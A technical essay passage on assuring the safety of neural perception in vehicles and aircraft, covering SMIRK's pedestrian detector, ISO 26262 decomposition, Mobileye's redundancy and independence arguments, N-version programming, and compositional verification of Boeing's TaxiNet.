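The first factor is the car's exposure to the hazard and depends only on the road. In this model, the second depends on the perception system, because the brakes always work once they engage. Engineers can therefore measure the two factors separately, the first by surveying roads and the second by testing the perception system.

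The perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object several times a second, and the car brakes when the estimate falls below a set threshold. The threshold is longer than the stopping distance, so the system has several chances to detect the object in time. The car hits the object only if the system misses every chance by overestimating the distance. Nobody knows how closely the errors in successive images are related, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which one miss means a miss every time. Even then, the probability of a collision can't exceed the lowest probability of a miss at any one of these chances.

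Suppose the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. A survey shows with 95% confidence that the road has fewer than 0.01 objects per km, or one per 100 km. Tests show with 95% confidence that the perception system misses an object on its last chance with a probability below 0.001. The car then has fewer than

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per km,

or one per 100,000 km. Each of the two statements has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the result is at least 90%.

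A miss probability below 0.001 in the perception system is sufficient for the car to meet the target. A car with a higher miss probability may still be safe, because the errors in successive images may be less closely related than the worst case assumes.

To show that a car is unsafe, engineers need a *necessary* condition, one that the perception system must meet for the car to reach the target. Vaicenavicius and colleagues derive one by assuming, optimistically, that errors in successive images are independent. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, takes ten images a second and has 10 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance. It then gets five or six chances to notice the object, and the optimistic calculation uses six. If it misses with probability *p* each time, it hits the object with probability *p*⁶. With exactly 0.01 objects per km, this probability has to be below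 0.001, so *p* has to be below about 0.32. A perception system with a higher miss probability at every chance fails the target even on the optimistic assumption. If *p* is between 0.001 and 0.32, the calculation doesn't show whether the car meets the target, and engineers need to know more about how misses cluster.

SMIRK's results suggest that misses cluster strongly. If the network alone missed 0.14% of images independently, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times higher. These dependent failures between successive uses of the same part make the pessimistic assumption look much closer to the truth than the optimistic one. Under the pessimistic assumption, a network that only just met SMIRK's 7% limit could miss the same 7% of pedestrians in every image.

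Measuring the two factors separately greatly reduces the driving needed. For a target of one collision per million km, engineers could try to show that both factors are below 0.001. If the true values are half that, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 16,000 test samples and 26,500 km of surveyed road give at least an 80% chance of proving each limit, with 90% confidence in the two together. Proving the target directly at the same confidence would take 2.3 million km without a collision. Engineers can also reuse the road survey when they change the network, and the perception tests when they move the car to similar roads with more or fewer objects.

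Vaicenavicius and colleagues offer this as a teaching example and don't claim it is realistic. It treats false alarms as harmless, although in traffic a car that brakes for no reason might be hit from behind. They also doubt that engineers can always analyse a network this way when they don't understand it. If the network fails only under a rare combination of conditions that nobody can predict, very large amounts of testing may be the only option.

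### Sharing a requirement between two elements

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, offers another way to divide a requirement. Engineers first rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur and how well a driver could control it. Together the ratings give an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL, from A up to D, which covers hazards such as losing the brakes on all four wheels. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management, or QM. The level determines how rigorously engineers have to develop and check the parts involved, much as aviation rules grade aircraft software by the harm it could cause.

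Developing a whole system to level D is expensive, so the standard allows *ASIL decomposition*. Engineers may assign a level D requirement to two redundant elements, each able to meet it alone, and develop both to level B. They may also develop one to C and the other to A, or one to D and the other to QM. The original level stays in brackets, as in B(D), because some obligations still depend on it. For example, engineers still have to integrate the two elements to the standard of level D, and the limits on random hardware failures stay the same.

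The two elements must be sufficiently independent. Level B work is more likely than level D work to leave a fault. The rule allows this because a fault in one element should leave the other working. If both elements share a power supply or a faulty piece of code, a single level B mistake can disable both, and the system is no safer than one built to level B throughout. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure and for ways a failure in one element could spread to the other.

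The levels describe how carefully people worked, not measured failure rates, so the rule doesn't mean that the failure rates of two level B elements multiply to a level D rate. For two perception channels, sufficient independence also requires that they don't miss the same pedestrians. Checking this takes data, and Mobileye has tried to do it for its own sensors.

In SMIRK, two elements can be redundant for one hazard and not for the other. The car brakes only if the radar, the pedestrian network, the anomaly detector and the rules all allow it, so any one of them can prevent ghost braking when another is wrong. But any one of them can also wrongly prevent braking for a real pedestrian, so there is no redundancy against that hazard. Even for ghost braking, it would be hard to argue that the pedestrian network and the anomaly detector are independent, because they use the same camera image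 and were trained on the same pedestrian figures.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that runs exactly as built and still misses a child hasn't malfunctioned in that sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, and SMIRK's developers followed a draft of it alongside AMLAS. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which extends the two earlier standards to learned components. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for these components from those of the vehicle, manage data sets through their own life cycle, build an assurance argument and monitor the components once the car is on the road.

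As of 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, and a third edition is in preparation. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must review within three years and then renew, turn into a full standard or withdraw. It describes the work and evidence that a learned component needs, but it doesn't set a miss rate for pedestrian detectors, so engineers still have to choose and justify one themselves.

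### Why "detect pedestrians" is only a guess at the requirement

Choosing the number would be easier if engineers could write down exactly what the network should detect. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a learned component to do and the explicit requirements that engineers build and test it against. Car makers never had to define a pedestrian for human drivers, who know that a person kneeling to change a tyre counts. Once a network takes over the task, somebody has to write that definition. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a credible set of concrete requirements for an open road, let alone a complete one. Developers often let the training data define the task instead, which works for common cases but gives little assurance about rare ones, which include most accidents.

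The SMIRK requirements contain many such decisions. A person sitting or lying in the road is outside the design domain. In practice, a pedestrian is one of eight figures in the simulator's catalogue, which has no girls or female road workers. The team gave animals and traffic cones as examples of objects that might cause ghost braking, but tested only with plain shapes. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the network's input includes very little of what a real road contains besides pedestrians.

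Some of the measurements also don't reflect the hazards well. If the network draws too small a box around a real child, the tester counts it as a false detection, even though braking for that child would be right. The AMLAS guidance suggests that boxes should be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. SMIRK applies this rule to the labels in its data but requires only a 50% overlap from the network's boxes. A box 10% too large in both dimensions would still have an overlap of 83%. Either rule may be reasonable, but neither follows from the requirement to brake for pedestrians.

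A mistake in the definition also undermines the calculation of collisions per kilometre, because the road survey and the perception tests must count the same objects. Suppose the perception tests left out a kind of object that accounts for one in every 100 on the road, and the network always misses it. The true probability of a miss is then about 0.011 instead of 0.001, and the car has a collision about every 9,000 km instead of every 100,000 km. Both sets of measurements could be accurate, and the engineers would see no sign of the error until the car was on the road.

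The requirement on the network therefore needs its own validation, separate from any test of the network. Expert review can find omissions, as it did with size and appearance. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest simulating a system that meets the stated requirements and observing what happens. For SMIRK, engineers could replace the network with a program designed to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, sometimes one at a time and sometimes several in a row, and count how many people the car hits. The SMIRK team tested the brake only with the actual network, which missed far fewer than 7%, so those tests are little evidence of whether the limit is strict enough. A retrained network that missed 6.9% would still meet that requirement, although nobody has tested how the car brakes with a network that poor.

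## Mobileye's argument that parts need less test data

In the simple car model above, a collision needs both an object in the car's path and a perception system that misses it, so engineers can measure two fairly common events instead of one rare one. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) turned this kind of multiplication into a general argument for building driving systems out of parts. They compare a single network, trained to turn sensor input directly into steering and braking commands, with a system whose parts do tasks that people understand, such as detecting vehicles or finding the lane. They argue that the divided system can need exponentially less data. Both have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because Shashua is the chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz the chief technology officer of Mobileye,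 which builds divided systems.

### Replacing one rare failure with several common ones

Suppose an undivided system may fail on at most a fraction ε of its inputs. In line with the 3/*n* rule, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, even just to tell whether the true failure probability is ε or 2ε. If ε is one in a billion, testers need at least hundreds of millions of inputs.

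Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then consider a failure that happens only when several things go wrong together. In their example, the car is in danger when its detector misses another vehicle (call this *z*₁) and that vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead (*z*₂). The probability of both is

P(*z*₁ and *z*₂) = P(*z*₂) × P(*z*₁ | *z*₂),

where P(*z*₁ | *z*₂) is the probability of a miss when a vehicle is in a dangerous position. Measuring that directly would take a large collection of dangerous situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace it with P(*z*₁), the probability of missing a vehicle anywhere in the image, which ordinary recordings can provide. They assume that the replacement is no smaller than the original, because nearby vehicles are easier to detect and unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead.

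To extend this to several parts, they allow the failures to be slightly related. They call *z*₁ *c-approximately independent* of *z*₂ if

P(*z*₁ | *z*₂) ≤ *c* × P(*z*₁).

If *c* is 1, a failure of the second part makes a failure of the first no more likely. If *c* is 10, it can make it up to ten times more likely. Now suppose that a function fails only when all *T* of its parts fail, and that each part's failure is *c*-approximately independent of the joint failure of the parts before it. Then

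P(all *T* parts fail) ≤ *c*ᵀ × P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂) × … × P(*z*ₜ),

with the last factor belonging to part number *T*.

In the paper's example, three parts each fail about once in a million inputs and *c* is 1.1. Since 1.1³ is 1.331, the probability that the function fails is at most about 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸. The paper gives 1.34, apparently by mistake. The true bound is slightly lower, 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁸, because the first part has no earlier part to depend on and needs no factor of *c*.

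The testers still have to show that each part fails at most once in a million inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a standard inequality for this. If a part handles *m* random inputs without failing, its failure probability is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/*m*, except for a chance δ of being misled by luck. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among three parts makes 4 ln(1/δ) equal to 4 ln 60, or about 16.4. So about 16 million inputs on which no part fails would support the figure of 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the function as a whole would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs. The three parts can share the same 16 million inputs if the developers didn't use them for training.

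The theorem reduces the test data needed only when a crash requires all of several events to happen together. It doesn't apply to a chain from camera to tracker to planner, where failure probabilities add up. Two undivided networks running side by side could use it if the car crashed only when both failed. The theorem therefore supports redundancy and counting how rarely a hazard arises, and dividing a system into meaningful parts doesn't guarantee either.

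### What it takes to show independence

The result depends heavily on *c*. Suppose two channels each fail once in a million trials. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10¹² trials. About 3 million trials without a failure can support the failure rate for each channel. Showing from data alone that the pair fails together no more than once in 10¹² trials takes about 3 × 10¹² trials, as many as an undivided system would need.

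Measuring *c* itself takes just as much data. Testers would have to collect cases in which the first channel fails and count how often the second fails too. To show that the second fails in at most one in a million of these cases, they would need about 3 million of them. Each case takes a million trials to find, so the total is again 3 × 10¹².

The testers could settle for a weaker claim. Three billion trials would produce about 3,000 failures of the first channel, and if the second worked in all of them, the testers could claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 such cases. The two channels would then fail together at most once in a billion trials. But running the pair for 3 billion trials without a joint failure supports the same claim. Multiplying the failure rates saves testing only if engineers have another reason, such as the design of the channels, to believe that *c* is small.

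*c* can be large even when each channel rarely fails. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is hard, and that each channel fails in one hard situation out of 100 and never in an easy one. Each channel then fails once in a million situations. But if one channel fails, the situation must be hard, so a second channel fails with a probability of one in 100 instead of one in a million, and *c* is 10,000. Three such channels all fail together once in 10¹⁰ situations, whereas multiplying their individual failure rates would give once in 10¹⁸.

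Testers who know which situations are hard can stage them. In this example, 30,000 staged trials without a joint failure of two channels would show that the channels fail together in at most one hard situation in 10,000, or one in 100 million situations overall. Staging greatly reduces the testing needed, but it leaves out every kind of hard situation that the testers didn't think of.

The assumption about dangerous vehicles can also fail in closed loop, where the car's driving depends on what it detects. By Bayes' rule, vehicles in dangerous positions are harder to detect than others exactly when missed vehicles are more likely than detected ones to be in dangerous positions. A car slows down for a vehicle it has detected and keeps a safe distance, but it drives on towards one it has missed. If its network tends to miss the same object in image after image, as SMIRK's results suggest, missed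 vehicles will end up directly ahead more often than detected ones. This wouldn't show up in recordings of human drivers, because the humans saw those vehicles and braked.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers ran into dependent failures long before cars used neural networks. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs, usually by majority vote. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Chen and Avizienis proposed the method as a software equivalent of duplicating hardware. The method's founding conjecture, according to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), was that independent designs fail independently.

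Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment was the first large-scale test of that conjecture, according to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014). The 27 program versions they tested failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same team later found that a few kinds of fault caused most of these joint failures. One possible explanation, given in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, is that programmers who share training, a programming language or reference materials tend to misinterpret a specification in the same way.

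Shared habits aren't even necessary. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that nobody can take independence for granted, and the reason fits in one line. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. Two versions written without any contact both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

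If versions failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be the first term alone. The second term is zero only when every input is equally hard, which is never true of real inputs. If each version, like the two channels in the earlier example, fails on one in ten of the hardest 1% of inputs and on no others, the second term makes joint failures 100 times as common as independence predicts, so *c* is 100.

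The experiment led to a dispute over how useful N-version programming still was. Avizienis held that developing versions independently greatly reduces the probability of correlated failures. Hatton partly replicated the experiment with a different program and again found that the versions didn't fail independently, but he argued that using several versions can make a system usefully more reliable. Both positions are compatible with Knight and Leveson's result. In the example with *c* at 100, two versions fail together a tenth as often as one fails alone, so the second version is worth having. But an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the pair's failure rate by a factor of 100. That error matters far more in an assurance case than in deciding whether to add a backup.

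Learned components can make the same mistakes if they share training data. SMIRK's pedestrian network and anomaly detector, for example, were trained on the same three human figures.

If different situations are hard for the two channels, each has its own θ, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how closely difficulty for one channel tracks difficulty for the other. The covariance is zero when the two are unrelated. It is negative when the situations that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, and the channels then fail together *less* often than independence predicts. Designers can aim for this by giving the channels different kinds of sensor.

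### Cameras in one channel, radar and lidar in the other

Many self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* argues that these sensors are complementary but not redundant, because the car needs all of them to build the model. Mobileye instead puts the cameras in one channel and the radar and lidar in another, and requires each channel to detect everything that matters for driving. Mobileye claims that the probability of missing a critical object is then the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it.

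There are physical reasons to expect the sensors' errors to be fairly independent. Low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar, and metal objects that cause radar errors seldom cause camera errors. The case for independence is weaker between lidar and cameras, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. Their errors may still differ, because a camera in bad weather tends to miss objects, whereas lidar may detect objects that aren't there when its pulses bounce off drops or snowflakes.

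To avoid braking for every false alarm from either channel, the car needs a rule for disagreements. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, presented at a company event in 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz proposed a majority vote among three systems, one each for camera, radar and lidar. If each is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or just under 3ε². Their example value for ε is one failure in 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as one trial, the vote fails about three times in a million hours, for misses and false alarms alike. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also favours majority voting because it reduces missed objects without adding emergency stops for objects that don't exist.

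Voting works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake hard, but not for the position of the lane, because three systems can give three different answers with no majority. For cases like this, Mobileye uses a scheme called *primary, guardian and fallback*. The primary and fallback systems each predict where the lane is, and the guardian only checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. If the guardian accepts the prediction, the car follows the primary. Otherwise, it follows the fallback.

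Going through the possible failures shows why a single one does no harm.

| Systems that fail | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Guardian rejects it, car follows fallback | Safe |
| Guardian | It wrongly rejects the primary, car follows fallback | Safe |
| Fallback | Guardian accepts the primary, car follows it | Safe |
| Primary and guardian | Guardian wrongly accepts the primary, car follows it | Unsafe |
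| Primary and fallback | Guardian rejects the primary, car follows fallback | Unsafe |
| Guardian and fallback | Guardian wrongly rejects the primary, car follows fallback | Unsafe |

An unsafe result requires at least two failures, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is again at most 3ε² if the failures are independent. Mobileye explains that for a yes-or-no decision, the scheme is the same as a majority vote. With the camera as primary, radar as guardian and lidar as fallback, the car does what the camera indicates if the radar agrees. Otherwise it follows the lidar, which will always agree with one of the other two.

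BMW uses a related design in its Personal Pilot L3, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. A "comfort channel" plans the driving with data from all the sensors. The car also computes safety constraints from each sensor channel separately, and if its current state violates two or more of them, it switches to a safe fallback path. Although the channels are redundant, the framework requires engineers to develop each one to its original integrity level, without the reduction that ASIL decomposition allows. That seems right, because ASIL decomposition would require each channel to be able to make the car brake by itself, and under a majority vote none of them can.

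### Mobileye's evidence that its channels are independent

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* presents a video of the camera-only car and compares the two sensor systems to two smartphones, which are very unlikely to fail at the same time. Mobileye also checks its perception software against billions of miles of recordings from customers' driver-assistance systems.

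The cars show that each channel can drive without the other, which a car that combines its sensors in one model can't show. The recordings can support a claim that the camera channel has a low failure rate. Neither the cars nor the recordings show how often both channels fail on the same object. Each channel can drive well alone while both have trouble with, say, a grey trailer in fog. The theorems in the 2024 presentation assume independence, and Mobileye doesn't appear to have published a measured rate of joint failures.

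At the failure rates in that presentation, Mobileye could test directly whether the channels fail independently and how often they fail together. If each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million hours, and 3 million hours without a joint failure would support that figure. At 25 miles per hour, this is 75 million miles, far less than Mobileye's recordings cover, although the recording cars would need both sets of sensors. Much more reliable channels are what would require 3 × 10¹² trials.

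Such a measurement would also catch common causes unrelated to the weather. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain that Mobileye labels much of its training data automatically, using expensive lidar and knowledge of what happened next in a recording. It then trains a large "teacher" network, which smaller networks for different products learn to imitate. If networks in both channels learned from the same labels or the same teacher, both could miss any kind of object that the labelling process misses, even in clear weather with every sensor working.

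### When every part works and the car still crashes

The product bound covers one function, such as avoiding other vehicles. To get from there to the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a second result. Let *g*₁ to *g*ₖ be the failures of the car's *k* safety functions. If there is at least an even chance that all the functions work, then

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × [P(*g*₁) + … + P(*g*ₖ)] + P(car fails | all functions work).

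The accompanying text describes the condition as a limit of one half on the probability that the car fails when all its parts work, but the proof uses the version given here. The result needs neither the condition nor the factor of 2. When the car fails, either some function has failed or none has. The probability that some function fails is at most the sum, and the probability that the car fails with no function having failed is at most the last term.

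That last term is the *residual*, and testing parts cannot reduce it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua regard it as covering events beyond the designers' control, such as a tyre exploding, and assume that its probability is close enough to zero. But by definition it includes every crash in which each part met its requirements. Such a crash can happen because the requirements leave out people in wheelchairs, because two parts meet contracts that don't fit together, or because no function on the list was meant to prevent the hazard.

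If the residual is one in 10 million, the car fails about once in 10 million inputs, even when tests of its parts support a figure of 10⁻¹⁸. Showing from data that the residual is below ε takes about 3/ε trials of the complete car, which is the burden that dividing the system was supposed to remove. Testers can avoid those trials only through validation, which means arguing that the list of functions is complete and that each function has the right requirements.

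Mobileye's later work gives more weight to such cases. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a low failure rate is necessary but not enough. They want a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers and to eliminate "unreasonable risk", and they want the provider to state openly where reasonable risk ends. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* calls drawing that line the central challenge.

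At a trade show in January 2025, Shashua gave examples of reasonable and unreasonable risks, which Driving Vision News reported in *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. He counted two tyres going flat at once as a reasonable risk and a baby lying on the road as an unreasonable one. Engineers can reproduce the situation with the baby on a test track, so they have to find and remove errors in handling it with the methods of ISO 21448. Redundancy is for the remaining rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce.

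This requires less independence than the 2016 paper did. If neither channel had learned to recognise a baby on the road, both would miss it every time, and the engineers would have to find the gap and fix it in both. The multiplication then has to hold only for the remaining errors, where it is more plausible. How many remain depends on how thoroughly the engineers searched, which is as hard to measure as the residual.

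### Learning with and without the intermediate steps

The 2016 paper is also framed as a comparison of training methods, but its theorem is about validation. It bounds the failure rate of existing parts, however they were made. In standard theory, the number of examples needed for training is roughly proportional to VC/ε, where VC is the *VC dimension*. This measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training an undivided system to take several orders of magnitude more data than validating it, but they don't prove that training the parts takes less data than training the whole.

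A small experiment supports this idea. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), networks were given *k* small images, each of one straight line, and had to combine a simple judgement about each line into a single answer. A network trained only on the final answer learned the task for one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 training steps. Networks learned the task much better, in 2,500 steps, when it was split into its two stages, each of which was easy by itself.

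Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give a theoretical example closer to driving. Three sensors each report the right answer except for independent errors with probability ε. Two of them, representing radar and lidar, are easy to interpret. The third, representing the camera, takes a training time *T* to learn. Training a network for each sensor and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three soon learns to rely on the easy sensors and reaches an error of about ε. After that, the camera helps only when the other two disagree, which happens in a fraction of about 2ε of the examples. The network therefore has very little to learn from and stays at that error for a time of about *T*/ε. If ε is one in 1,000, that is roughly a thousand times as long as it takes to learn the camera separately. The example is artificial and concerns training time with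 a standard training method, so it doesn't show that a single network can't reach the lower error.

Research on language models, which often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, has produced more general results. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a function that a machine applies *T* times in a row, adding one symbol to its text each time. The last symbol is the answer. One learner trains only on questions and answers, while another also trains on every step. Both then have to predict answers to new questions.

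A learner that sees only the answers needs a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to *T* times the function's VC dimension, and for some classes of function no method can do substantially better. If the learner also sees the steps, the logarithm of *T* replaces *T* in this bound. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows that the number of examples needed with the steps visible doesn't depend on *T* at all, for any class with a finite VC dimension. Without the steps, the number can grow at almost any rate from constant to proportional to *T*, depending on the class, so seeing them can reduce the examples needed by a factor of *T* or hardly at all.

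Joshi and colleagues found a larger gap in computing time. They studied functions that add up weighted inputs and check whether the total passes a threshold. With the steps visible, the standard method of linear programming finds a suitable function quickly. No learning method can be fast in general from the answers alone, provided that problems such as breaking RSA encryption are as hard as cryptographers believe.

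These results apply only partly to a car, because they assume the same function at every step, and a car's detector, tracker and planner do different jobs. Joshi and colleagues note that with a different function at each step, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to *T* even when the learner sees every step, and that a learner given only the final answers needs at most a logarithmic factor more. In theory, then, seeing every step in a chain of different parts does little to reduce the number of examples needed. It can still save computing time, because the learner can work on one step at a time.

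Learning the final answer directly is sometimes easier than learning each step. Joshi and colleagues construct a class of functions whose first step labels *D* special inputs arbitrarily and whose second step always outputs 0. A learner needs no examples to predict the final answer, but learning the first step accurately can take at least *D*/2 examples. Hanneke and colleagues mention a case, outside the classes with finite VC dimension, where the answer takes no examples to learn if the number of steps is even, but is impossible to learn if the number is odd, even with every step visible.

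Extra information about the steps can't hurt a learner that is free to ignore it, but requiring each step to be right creates extra work. A car that has to stop for any large animal doesn't need to tell a cow from a horse. If the team requires the detector to make that distinction anyway, it has to collect and label examples of both and test the detector on them. In return, the team gets an output that it can check separately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this extra labeling when they list not having to label the parts' outputs as an advantage of end-to-end training.

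## Steering an aircraft by camera: proofs assembled from parts

Mobileye's bound on the failure rate of a whole car leaves a remainder for crashes in which every part met its requirements. Researchers in formal verification try to rule out such failures by writing down what each part guarantees, then proving that the guarantees together keep the system safe. Several have worked on TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

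From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses this loop against two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line to remain on the taxiway, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would be hard to steer back from there.

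### Why nobody verifies it whole

In *model checking*, software explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for unsafe ones. This works for a controller and a simple model of how an aircraft moves. To cover the complete system, the model would have to include every image the camera might take. The number of possible colour images at 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits. Engineers would also need an exact description of how a scene, such as a wet taxiway at dusk, turns into pixels, and nobody has one.

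Tools that analyse a neural network by itself, like those used on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handle only networks of modest size. Even a proof about TaxiNet would show nothing about how the aircraft moves until someone connected that proof to the steering.

### A proof in two halves

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes that connection. Call the two parts of a system M₁ and M₂, and let P be the safety property that the whole system must have. Engineers choose an assumption A about how M₂ behaves and prove two things:

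1. M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The first proof doesn't involve the inner workings of M₂, and the second doesn't involve M₁, so engineers can use a different tool for each proof.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu's *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) illustrates the rule with a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. M₁ is the brakes and the vehicle, and M₂ is a network that classifies camera images. The assumption is that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. A model checker can show that the car stops within three seconds after the network outputs "red". The second proof, which remains to be done, must show that the network outputs "red" for every image of a red light.

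Nobody can prove this for all images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest proving it for some. They group training images that are close together and have the same label, draw a region around each group, and use a network verifier to check that the label stays the same throughout the region. The network's contract then covers only the regions that pass. For any other image, a runtime guard has to make the car take a safe action.

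The method has been tried on handwritten digits and on a collision-avoidance network that takes five numbers as input. The traffic light is only an illustration. The method would probably be much weaker on camera images. Two photographs of the same light taken a second apart can differ in almost every pixel, so regions small enough to verify may contain few of the images that the car's camera will capture.

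### Working out what the network may get wrong

Engineers can also start with the controller and calculate how the network must behave for the system to be safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do this for TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first check the controller and the aircraft's movements with perfect position estimates, so that any failure they find comes from the controller. Then they allow the estimates to be wrong. Software marks the unsafe states and works backwards to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. Excluding exactly those sequences gives the *weakest assumption*. A network is safe with this controller if and only if it satisfies that assumption.

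In a toy version that models only the heading, the aircraft is either straight or turned roughly 12 to 35 degrees to the left or right. If the network outputs "left", the controller steers one step to the right, and if it outputs "right", the controller steers one step to the left. If it outputs "straight", the controller does nothing.

Suppose the aircraft is straight and the network wrongly reports a left turn. The controller steers right, so the aircraft is turned right. If the network reports left again, the controller steers further right and the aircraft passes the 35-degree limit. Any other report would have kept it within the limit. The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft within the limit is therefore that the network never reports a turn in the opposite direction to the real one, which rules out only two of the six possible kinds of wrong report.

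Testers can use this assumption as a requirement on the network. An aircraft could also check it while running, but only if it knew its true heading, which it relies on the network to find. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version that uses only the network's reports. In the toy example, an aircraft that starts straight could reject a second report of a left turn if no right turn had been reported in between, because it should already have corrected the first turn. If wind had pushed the aircraft left again, this check would reject a correct report.

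### Replacing the network with a table

Păsăreanu and colleagues counted how often TaxiNet reported each heading on 11,108 images with known positions, which Boeing supplied. They number the three headings, but this section uses the names from the toy example.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
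| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet violates the toy assumption on 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft is turned right, so the second half of the proof fails. Engineers can still calculate how likely the aircraft is to become unsafe. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this by replacing the camera and the network in the model with the table, leaving the controller and the aircraft's movements unchanged. When the aircraft is straight, for example, the model outputs a left turn with a probability of 30.4%. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one, and standard software can calculate its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The table's size depends on the number of positions it distinguishes, so the network can be any size.

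In the toy example, an aircraft that starts straight can pass the limit within two steps in only one way that has ever shown up in the data. The network must wrongly report left, and then do so again once the aircraft has turned right. The probability is

0.304 × 0.107 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%.

After three steps it is 6.7%. These figures come from a toy controller that is cruder than the real one, so they don't describe Boeing's system, but they show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. TaxiNet mistakes straight for left ten times as often as right for left, but neither mistake is enough by itself.

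The zero in the table means that no such error occurred in 2,101 images, which by the 3/*n* rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the probability of staying safe, because each entry is based on a limited number of images.

They then add a runtime check. They extract rules from the network's internal workings about when its answers are likely to be right, and the aircraft uses only images that satisfy these rules. If an image fails, the camera takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row the aircraft stops or goes into a safe mode. 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%) pass. The engineers build a new error table from these and repeat the analysis. Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that such checks can make the whole system safer. If a check halved the probability of both mistakes in the toy example,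 the probability of passing the limit within two steps would fall by three quarters, to 0.8%.

The check also has the drawback that it sometimes stops the aircraft. Each reading gets three attempts, and the probability that all three fail is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. Over 40 readings, the aircraft would have about a one in five chance of stopping somewhere. That is acceptable for an experiment on a taxiway, where stopping is usually safe, but it would disrupt normal airport operations.

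### Separate tables for light and dark

The Boeing images include bright and dark scenes, and a single table averages over both. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the two and found that TaxiNet identifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet was right on 964 bright images and wrongly reported a turn to one particular side on 44. On dark images, it was right on 499 and made that mistake on 621.

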